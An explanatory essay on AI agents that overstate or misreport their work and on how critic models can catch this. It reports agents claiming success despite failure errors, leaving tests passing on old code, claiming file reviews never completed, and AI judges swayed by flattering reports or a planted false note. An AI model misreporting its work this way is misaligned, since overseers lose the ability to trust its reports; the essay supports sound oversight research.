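A critic can't detect some overstatements if it sees only the finished text. Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes AI agents that oversell their work and almost never express doubt about its quality. One agent ran a script to set up new machines. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent reported only that the task was done. Someone who hadn't seen the errors would find nothing overstated in that report.

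Another agent was supposed to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. It wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The tests passed because they still ran the old code. The agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. A critic would need the instructions and the code as well as the test results to detect the problem.

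Greenblatt draws mostly on personal experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on unusually difficult tasks, and acknowledges that some failures may reflect limited ability. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* found similar behaviour in a controlled test of twelve newer models. The models reviewed sets of files in 1,140 runs and left at least one file unopened in 68 percent of them. In 53 percent of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 27 percent it did not mention the gap. A critic that judges one claim at a time can catch the false claims if it has the log, but it cannot catch an unmentioned gap because there is no claim to flag. It therefore also needs to compare the whole report with the user's request.

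Rewarding the report alone could make the problem worse, because an agent that admits its review is incomplete may score lower than one that hides it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* suggests this as a possible cause but does not test it. It also notes that OpenAI had trained models to admit failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 94 percent of their incomplete runs.

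Access to the record does not guarantee that a judge will rely on it. Greenblatt found that AI reviewers often believed an agent's flattering write-up, sometimes even when told to look for the exact kind of cheating the agent had done. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives an example of the opposite error. A judge could inspect a database to check whether an agent had moved its contents correctly. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but still failed the agent because a false note from a supposed expert said the work was faulty.

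Developers can reduce this influence by using a program to extract each claim, such as "all tests pass", from the agent's report. The critic then receives the claim with the instructions, code and logs, but without the agent's assessment of how well the work went. To test whether this works, developers can add false praise or criticism to some of the records and check that the critic's verdicts stay the same.
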